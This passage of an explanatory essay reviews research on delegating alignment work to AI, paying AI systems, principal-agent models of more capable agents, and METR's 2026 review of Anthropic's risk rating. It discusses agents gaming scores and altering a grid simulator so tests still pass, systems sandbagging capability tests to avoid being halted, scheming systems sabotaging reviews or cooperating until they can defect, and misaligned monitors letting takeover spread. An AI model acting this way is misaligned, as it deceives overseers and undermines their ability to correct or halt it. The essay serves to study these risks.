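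Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect hidden mistakes but do not estimate how common they would be. The two Anthropic studies do not establish this either, because both used problems that a computer could score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is harder to supervise.

### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful, mainly because some alignment research is easier to check. He distinguishes work to improve a numerical score, ordinary science, and what he calls conceptual research. Ordinary science needs judgement, but experiments and mathematical proof have helped scientists agree on a great deal. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, as in philosophy or predictions about the distant future, and their record is much worse.

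Much alignment research is ordinary science, such as training a model on insecure code to see whether it starts to misbehave on other tasks. AI models are unusually easy to experiment on, because researchers can look inside them and rerun a test in minutes. Carlsmith therefore proposes delegating this kind of research to AI systems first, and using a great deal of it to find out how far people can trust them with the rest of alignment research.

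He suggests several ways of doing this. Researchers could hide recent results in a specialised field from an AI system and see whether people outside that field can use the system to reach the same results. They could train a model on easy problems and check whether it behaves as well on harder ones that people can still mark. They could also plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them.

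Researchers could also use planted flaws to measure how much the errors of several checks overlap. Suppose they plant 1,000 flaws and each of five checks misses 200. If the errors were independent, they would expect fewer than one flaw to escape all five checks. If 100 flaws escape all five, half of each check's errors are shared, as in the middle row of the table, and the researchers would know not to treat five clean reports as five separate pieces of evidence. However, the test would reveal little about flaws that nobody has imagined, because researchers can't plant them.

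Bowkis and colleagues suggest some similar experiments, so the two sides agree on much of what to do next. They disagree about how much success on checkable work would prove. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if nobody can assess the hardest work, nobody can directly confirm that good behaviour on easier work carries over to it. They also think apparently simple experiments involve many small judgements, such as which behaviour to look for. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to fit the different kinds of evidence together. But he doubts that the first AI systems able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts will require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

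The Anthropic studies support the first half of Carlsmith's proposal. Agents can already do useful research cheaply when there is a reliable score. The tricks in the April study are a warning about the second half, since experienced researchers designed that score to be hard to game and still failed to foresee what the agents would do. The researchers did catch many of the tricks and could then test the methods on new data. Carlsmith's proposal depends on researchers being able to do the same without a reliable score.

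Scheming would make all of this harder. Carlsmith compares it to reviewing the work of an employee who wants the company to fail. The reviewer would have to look for sabotage designed to escape that particular reviewer. A scheming AI system could also behave well in every experiment that tests its behavior. In 2025, Carlsmith thought that the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that the first systems able to do expert research might not be either. If they were, he would first look for another plan. As a last resort, he would use them, but only for research that people could check thoroughly, and only until that research had produced a way to rule out scheming.

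### Paying AI systems for their work

A scheming system might also sandbag, hiding what it can do and handing in poor research. Even if the developer recognised the research as poor, they would still lack the good research the system could have done. Paying the system might give it a reason to do better.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They argue that these rights would make people safer from systems whose aims differ from ours. Such a system has a reason to disable people before they switch it off or retrain it, and people have a reason to act first. The rights would allow the two sides to trade, which could make peace worth more to both.

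The table gives the value of each choice to either side, with invented figures.

| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace, without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Keep the peace, with trade | 7 | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Without trade, attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. Contracts that enable trade make peace possible but do not guarantee it, because each side does best to keep the peace only if it expects the other to do so. If it expects an attack, it should still attack first.

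The proposal assumes that the AI system wants something it can buy. A system that cares only about its current task would have no use for wages or property, and one that would accept nothing less than control of the world would reject any payment people could afford. Payment might work for a system with lasting but limited aims, such as running its own projects or supporting a cause.

The system must also believe that people will pay. Suppose rebelling gives it a 10% chance of taking resources it values at 100, and it gets nothing if it fails. Rebellion is then worth 10 on average. If the developer offers a payment worth 15 and the system is 80% sure of receiving it, the offer is worth 12 and the system should accept. If it is only 50% sure, the same offer is worth 7.5 and it should refuse. The developer would then have to promise more than 20 for the system to accept.

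Enforceable contracts are meant to remove this doubt, because a developer who broke a promise would have to pay damages. But a legislature that grants rights to AI systems can also revoke those rights. Developers also control almost everything a model sees and routinely test models in invented situations, so a model would have good reason to suspect that an offer was another test. If the developer retired the model before paying, somebody else would have to claim the money and spend it as the model had wished. Like Benjamin Franklin, the model would then be relying on trustees it could not supervise.

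Even a perfectly enforceable contract has to specify what the payment is for. A court cannot decide whether an AI system has delivered a correct safety assessment if no expert can tell. The developer could withhold payment until the next model had worked safely for ten years, but the payment would come too late to prevent a disaster, and a scheming system might behave well for that long. Payment is more useful for things that people can confirm, such as a gap the AI system reports in the monitoring system. Rewarding a system for revealing hidden aims is harder, because a system without any could invent some to collect the reward.

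Owning property would also make AI systems more powerful. A system that earned money from research could use it to rent computers or hire people, including for purposes its developer would oppose. Salib and Goldstein's argument suggests in reply that a property owner has a reason to preserve the laws that protect its property. That reason lasts only while the owner needs those laws, much as the East India Company's employees in Bengal needed the Company to send their fortunes home.

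## Whether more capable agents are harder to direct

AI systems that own property or do most of their developers' research would be more useful to people and have more power over them. In 2019 Robin Hanson and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about what people would lose from this as the systems improve.

### The dispute between Christiano and Hanson

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways people might slowly lose control. Christiano did not expect a single malicious machine to seize power overnight.

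One difficulty in directing more capable agents concerns proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less help to Bob if he wants to know whether Alice would improve society, because nobody can score the answer quickly. Machine learning is a powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expected it to help most with goals that are easy to measure. Police forces might use it to reduce complaints, at first by preventing crime and later by discouraging people from complaining. He expected people to notice such failures and choose better proxies, until the world became too complex for them to do this without AI systems that had proxies of their own.

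Christiano's other concern is that training could produce systems that seek influence for their own purposes. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training, and these systems would perform well because pleasing developers is a good way to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour could favour systems that are good at seeming well behaved. They might cooperate until a war or a cyberattack left people unable to recover from many systems failing at once, and then stop cooperating. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems.

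In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) replied that Christiano was describing an agency problem, and that a large literature on such problems had found nothing so severe. He argued that people who do twice as much through agents probably lose about twice as much to agency problems but still come out ahead. Models of agency usually assume that agents reason perfectly, yet the rents and losses in them are modest. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers and suspected that the child would do better with more capable ones.

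Hanson also listed conditions that do make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, results that depend partly on luck, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can coordinate with each other. Intelligence is not on his list, but it could make some of these conditions better and others worse. Copies of an AI model can easily replace one another, which should help the principal, but they may also coordinate easily, which should make them harder to manage.

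### How large the agent's share would have to be

Suppose an agent produces 100 and keeps or wastes 10% of it, so the principal gets 90. An abler agent produces 1,000. If its share is s, the principal gets 1,000(1 − s), which is less than 90 only if s is more than 91%. In general, if output grows by a factor of g, the principal is worse off only if

s > 1 − 0.9/g.

| Growth in output | Principal's income if the agent's share stays at 10% | Share above which the principal is worse off |
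|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 180 | 55% |
| 10 times | 900 | 91% |
| 100 times | 9,000 | 99.1% |

Hanson's argument is strong on this measure. If an agent's share rose from 10% to 50% while total output rose from 100 to 1,000, the agent would look terrible, but the principal would have 500 instead of 90.

Christiano answered that he did not expect unusually large rents. In his account, the main loss comes later, when AI systems use the influence they have accumulated. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while people's grows by 3%. After 70 years, people are about eight times as rich, and AI systems own half of everything. After 100 years, people are 19 times as rich as at the start, and AI systems own 88%. People never become poorer, so they would get no warning from their incomes of what the AI systems might do with their share.

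In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) compare this to an employee who spends her wages on a gun and later shoots her employer. An agency model would include the wages but not the shooting.

Hanson and Christiano also seem to disagree about how much people need. Hanson compares people to retirees, which suggests that people need laws to protect their savings but do not need to run the world. Christiano thinks it would be a serious loss if present human values became one minor force among many, even if nobody went hungry.

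In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse on average, counting the futures in which people succeed. If they failed as badly as possible, he expected the loss to be close to 100%. His estimate therefore allows for a fairly small chance of a very large loss. Evidence about typical rents cannot rule out that chance.

### What the older models take for granted

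Carlier and Davidson asked several economists whether agency theory counts against Christiano's account, and concluded that the theory provides little evidence either way. Most of the theory's models assume that the principal reasons as well as the agent does, knows every action the agent could take, and can rely on a court to enforce the contract.

A principal who can predict what the agent will do and can refuse to hire it cannot lose, on average, by having the choice. In Biais and Landier's model of fund managers, for example, rents stop rising at the point where clients would do equally well alone. In models that assume such a principal, the result that an abler agent never leaves her worse off than having no agent therefore follows partly from the assumptions.

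Hanson replied that some models do combine a less rational principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that the rents in them are not huge. Carlier and Davidson searched for such models and asked contract theorists, but found only two. When a reader asked Hanson for examples, he suggested three papers, but in each the principal was either perfectly rational or no more limited than the agent.

He also argued that real principals fail to think of things all the time, and that if this caused large losses, economists would have had to include it in their models to explain the agency problems they see. He concluded that people who expect AI to be different should produce a model that shows why, which is a reasonable demand. Patients look for the most capable surgeon they can find, although they understand little of what surgeons do, but surgeons answer to their profession and to the courts.

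This was Armstrong's main objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). He answered Hanson's example with real child rulers, including Edward V of England and Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya (in present-day Thailand) whose chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong wrote that agents betray their principals completely "when they can get away with it". He argued that economists study agents whom institutions can punish, so the modest losses they find may be due to the institutions.

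A reader pointed out that adult rulers were deposed too, so a list of deposed children proves little without a comparison of rates. The regents of England and Cairo offer a partial test because the children in both places were about equally helpless. English regents rarely took the throne, while Cairo's repeatedly did, which supports Armstrong's point about institutions. The contrast also partly supports Hanson, because a wide gap in ability was not enough to cause a coup.

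Another reader suggested that Hanson had answered the wrong question. Hanson asked whether agents are dangerous on average, while Christiano was concerned with whether at least one powerful system would be. If each of 1,000 systems independently had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the average system would be very safe, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

Carlier and Davidson were less worried than Armstrong about enforcement. They thought that people who could not enforce contracts with AI systems would soon notice and stop using the systems. But the East India Company's directors noticed that their council in Bengal was evading orders and kept employing it because the revenue looked good.

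### More things the agent can do

"Capability" covers several changes that may not happen together. A more capable agent may have more options and be harder to check or dismiss, all of which tend to make it harder to direct. It may also understand the principal better and face more rivals, which tend to make it easier to direct.

The worked example of a bonus for success shows how a new option can harm the principal. The agent could work or shirk, and the principal offered a bonus of 20 and expected to net 64. Suppose an abler agent can also produce a worthless imitation that always passes for success, at an effort cost of 2. Faking nets the agent 18, compared with 10 for either working or shirking. A principal who hasn't thought of faking pays the bonus for nothing and loses 20. If she had thought of it, she would have offered no bonus, let the agent shirk and netted 50.

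Carlier and Davidson cite a more dramatic example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, and it invents a catalyst that does this by using up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Carlier and Davidson doubt that economic models can help much with such cases, because the modeller has to decide what the agent can do and what the principal has overlooked, and the disaster follows directly from those assumptions. Hanson replied that supply and demand is also a simple model and is still useful.

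Newer models deal with what an agent will tell a principal who has overlooked something. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) models a buyer who has not thought of every cost her supplier might have. Before she offers any contracts, the supplier can tell her about the possibilities she has missed. If she has missed only high costs, suppliers with those costs always tell her, because otherwise she would offer too little for them to accept. If she has missed only low costs, no supplier tells her.

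A simplified version with invented figures shows why. A buyer values a machine part at 100 and thinks it costs either 40 or 60 to make, with equal chances. Her best offer is 60, which any supplier will accept, and she gains 40. A supplier with a new process that costs only 20 also accepts, and makes a profit of 40. If he told her about the process and she thought there was a 50% chance that he had it, her best offer would fall to 40 and his profit to 20. A supplier with a cost of 40 would then lose his whole profit of 20, so he has no reason to mention the process either.

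The silence does this buyer very little harm, because she gets the part at the price she expected and misses only a better bargain. Not knowing what else an agent could do can be far more harmful, as with the faked success.

Francetich and Schipper also describe two earlier models in which the agent is aware of more than the principal. In Auster and Pavoni's model, the agent reveals only extreme actions. In Lei and Zhao's, principals who have overlooked more of what might happen let the agent choose from a large set of projects. If people behave the same way with AI systems, the people who understand the least will give those systems the most freedom.

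In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent with a slightly wrong goal and very many options. The designer gives it a fixed proxy that scores outcomes, and the agent finds the plan that scores highest. They state conditions under which a random or simple agent is safe and an extremely capable one brings about a catastrophe. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns a higher score for fewer outages. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts part of the grid down, so the agent relaxes the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests, and it gets these changes accepted, which an incompetent agent could not have done.

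Their main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ D/p.

Here p is the best chance a capable agent has, on average, of bringing about any one outcome. D measures the gap between acceptable performance and what a capable agent would achieve with an arbitrary goal. If acceptable performance is 0.5, an arbitrary goal scores about 0.001 and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A developer could easily supply that much. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes and the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are.

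The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, so learning that people dislike a blackout in Paris would not suggest that they dislike one in Lyon. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption for groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would probably still be enormous. But language models generalise from one case to the next, so the theorem is more convincing as a warning about fixed goals than as an estimate of the danger.

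They also prove that some limit on capability makes even a crude proxy useful. An agent that pursues the proxy only a little can do better than one that ignores it, while an agent that pursues it as far as possible does much worse. Similarly, in Holmström and Milgrom's model, a small bonus for passing tests improved the code and a large one ruined it.

### Checking an agent that can hide its ability

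Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study a principal who must decide how much freedom to give an agent without knowing its aims or abilities. They assume that an agent can appear less able than it is, by deliberately doing badly in a test, but cannot appear more able.

Suppose the right action is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, and the principal's loss is the square of the error. If she orders the agent always to choose 5, her average loss is 8.3. If she instead lets an agent that can see the right number choose freely, her loss is 1 if the agent prefers to go 1 above it and 16 if the agent prefers to go 4 above it. She should let the agent with the small bias choose freely and order the one with the large bias to choose 5.

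If the abler agents have the smaller bias, the principal can set a hard test and free whoever passes, because the more biased agents can't pass it. If the abler agents have the larger bias, a test is useless, because she would want to free whoever fails and the abler agents would fail on purpose. If half of all agents are of each kind, freeing them all gives an average loss of 8.5, so she does slightly better to restrict them all, even though she loses the help of the less biased ones.

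Bergemann and colleagues prove in general that, among agents with larger or smaller sets of actions to choose from, testing works perfectly when abler agents are less biased and is futile when they are more biased. So how hard it is to direct abler AI systems depends partly on whether their alignment improves with their abilities. Measured rates of cheating by coding agents do not yet show a steady trend either way.

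Even a well-aligned system may hide what it can do. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, considers people who would halt any AI system they knew to be highly capable. If hiding ability takes little effort and is hard to detect, every capable system that values continuing its work has a reason to do badly on capability tests. Poor results would therefore not show that a system lacked ability, nor would evidence of hiding show that it was misaligned. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt should not depend on capability alone.

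Bergemann and colleagues also show that, in theory, people can use a weak AI system to supervise a strong one even if the weak system has an unknown bias. People give the weak system a list of reward rules for the strong one, designed so that the weak system does best by picking the rule that makes the strong one do what people want. The weak system must be able to see the strong one's bias, for example by reading its reasoning, and the strong one must respond to rewards as the theory predicts. The first condition will be harder to meet if strong systems' reasoning becomes harder to read.

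### When the agent no longer needs the principal

The history of viziers and generals shows that an agent's skill is most dangerous when it helps him survive a quarrel with his ruler. Mohseni models a similar problem with AI systems that depend less and less on people. In his model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, and people need some share x of it to be as well off as they were before AI. If people stop cooperating, the AI loses part of its output.

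An AI that does not care about people will give up resources only to keep their cooperation, so it will give up at most the fraction of output it would lose without them. If people need a tenth of the resources, trade can protect them only while the AI would lose more than a tenth of its output without them. If it could do everything alone, trade would not protect them at all.

People could also threaten to destroy output. If they could destroy output worth 20, they would put at risk 20% of what an AI producing 100 makes, which is enough to secure their tenth. If the AI produced 1,000, the same threat would put only 2% at risk, which is not enough.

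After that, people depend on how much the AI cares about them. Let α be the weight it puts on human welfare and 1 − α the weight it puts on its own output. Leaving people their share costs it κx of output, where κ is what it can make from one unit of resources. It gives people a benefit b, equal to their welfare before AI, which is about 0.63 in Mohseni's model. The AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if αb ≥ (1 − α)κx, which means

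α ≥ κx/(κx + b).

With x at a tenth, the required weight rises towards 100% as the AI becomes more capable.

| AI's output per unit of resources | Least weight on human welfare |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 100 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% |

Mohseni says that the exact percentages depend on the units used to measure the two sides' welfare. The upward trend depends on the AI always having a valuable use for more resources. If its goals were limited, or if the share that people need shrank as fast as κ grew, the required weight would stop rising. Better technology lets people live well on less, but Mohseni doubts that this can continue without limit, because people still need land, food and energy.

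This model concerns the later stage that worried Christiano, when AI systems bargain with people as a separate power and are no longer employees whom people can decline to hire. It therefore does not contradict Hanson's claim about rents. Hanson's answer for this later stage is law. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce the law against the most capable AI systems. If the enforcer is another AI system, people depend on how much that system cares about them.

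### Understanding what the principal wants

Capability helps most clearly when a principal's instructions are incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that AI systems fill the gaps from culture and law, and a more capable system should be better at this. For example, a client who says "book me the cheapest flight" does not have to rule out flights from another continent.

How much the principal gains from an agent that understands them better depends on why the agent goes wrong. Suppose the agent's misunderstanding of the principal and the difference in their aims can each be measured, and the total loss is the sum of their squares. If the misunderstanding is 3 and the difference in aims is 1, perfect understanding reduces the loss from 10 to 1. If the two values are swapped, it reduces the loss only from 10 to 9. Better understanding may even make the results worse, because an agent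 that knows exactly what a reviewer looks for can supply that and neglect everything else.

Greater understanding could also make an AI system less likely to accept correction. Russell argues that a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to defer to them. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance that its plan is wrong, a wrong plan would do 50 units of harm, and the delay while a person checks would do 5. Checking prevents 10 units of harm on average, so the machine should wait. If its estimate falls to 5%, checking prevents only 2.5 units and it should go ahead. Going ahead is fine if the lower estimate is justified, but the people it works for may have no way to tell.

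Marklund and colleagues' theorem concerns a goal fixed in advance, so they suggest letting an AI system keep learning about people's preferences while it works. The system's ability to learn would then serve as a safeguard, provided that people can still recognise bad outcomes and the system does not influence what they tell it.

### Competition among agents

Carlier and Davidson point out that copying an AI system is much easier than training another human expert, so AI agents may face more competition than people do. In the worked example, however, extra applicants did not remove the rent. Competition helps more when the principal can use one agent to learn about another.

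In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, two AI agents have unknown biases, and the principal makes each one's reward depend partly on what the other does. If she knows how their biases are related, she can design the rewards so that both do almost exactly what she wants. Francetich and Schipper describe Pram and Schipper's procurement auction, in which a mediator collects what each bidder knows and passes it on, and bidders revise their reports until nobody wants to add anything. The auction reveals possibilities that a single supplier would not have disclosed. Both methods could fail if the agents are copies of one model that act together.

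Prices may also restrain AI agents. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents care about both profit and a score that is worthless to the owners. The agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to raising the score. If they all divert more, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Useful work by AI then becomes more profitable at the margin, which draws some capacity back to it.

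But diversion in this model also raises the chance of a disaster that destroys most of the economy's output but does not affect the agents' scores. If agents expect a disaster, they have less reason to do useful work, so they divert more, which makes the disaster more likely. For one set of parameter values, the economy can settle into any of three states.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Expected human consumption, as a share of the maximum |
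|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 17% |
| 87% | 99% | 1.5% |

The middle state is unstable, because a small change in expectations moves the economy away from it. If the economy has 50% more AI capacity and nothing else changes, only a bad state remains, in which agents divert about 94% of their capacity and people can expect to consume less than 1% of the original maximum. Hanson asked for this kind of model, in which more AI leaves people much worse off. Each firm's owner would still want the extra capacity, because one firm has almost no effect on the overall risk.

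Pinter chose these figures to illustrate the possibility, and they include a disaster that destroys 99% of output. Pinter then asked leading AI models for more plausible figures, and their central estimates led to a single state with little diversion. That is weak evidence, since the models were estimating the reliability of systems like themselves. Pinter also finds that people can gain if firms together move a little spending from AI capacity to verification.

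Competition among AI systems for resources can work against people, because an aligned system leaves some resources to people, while a misaligned one keeps them and can grow faster. In Mohseni's model, misaligned systems spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share that aligned systems leave to people. If that share is 10% and a misaligned system loses half its resources when caught, monitors have to catch at least 20% of misaligned systems to stop the spread. Suppose the monitors are AI systems from the same population and would catch 40% if every monitor were aligned. Misaligned systems then die out if they start as less than half of the population and take over if they start as more than half.

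Competition among principals has a similar effect. Christiano replied to the example of the child monarch that the child loses when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to leave more and more decisions to his own advisers, including ones he can't follow. A ruler with no rivals could choose a slower adviser whom he understood.

### Why METR judged the risk low in 2026

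A more capable model can make fewer mistakes and still do more damage. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an example in *Claude Mythos* (2026), about the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April. Mythos misbehaved less often than earlier models, but people were likely to give it more important work and watch it less closely. Anthropic accepted that its best-aligned model so far could also have the most dangerous failures. If a model fails a third as often but each failure does ten times as much damage, the expected damage more than triples. Hanson could reply that the model's work may also be worth ten times as much.

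In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report.

METR, which had studied the risks from AI agents inside four companies earlier in the year, reviewed that rating in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the review as questioning the method but affirming the result. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's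 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's judgement concerns catastrophe, not the everyday harm from poor work, so it does not show that more capable agents are worse agents on average. But the low rating depends on limits to capability that AI developers are working to remove. Each large increase in capability removes some of that protection, and better monitoring or alignment would have to replace it for the risk to stay low.
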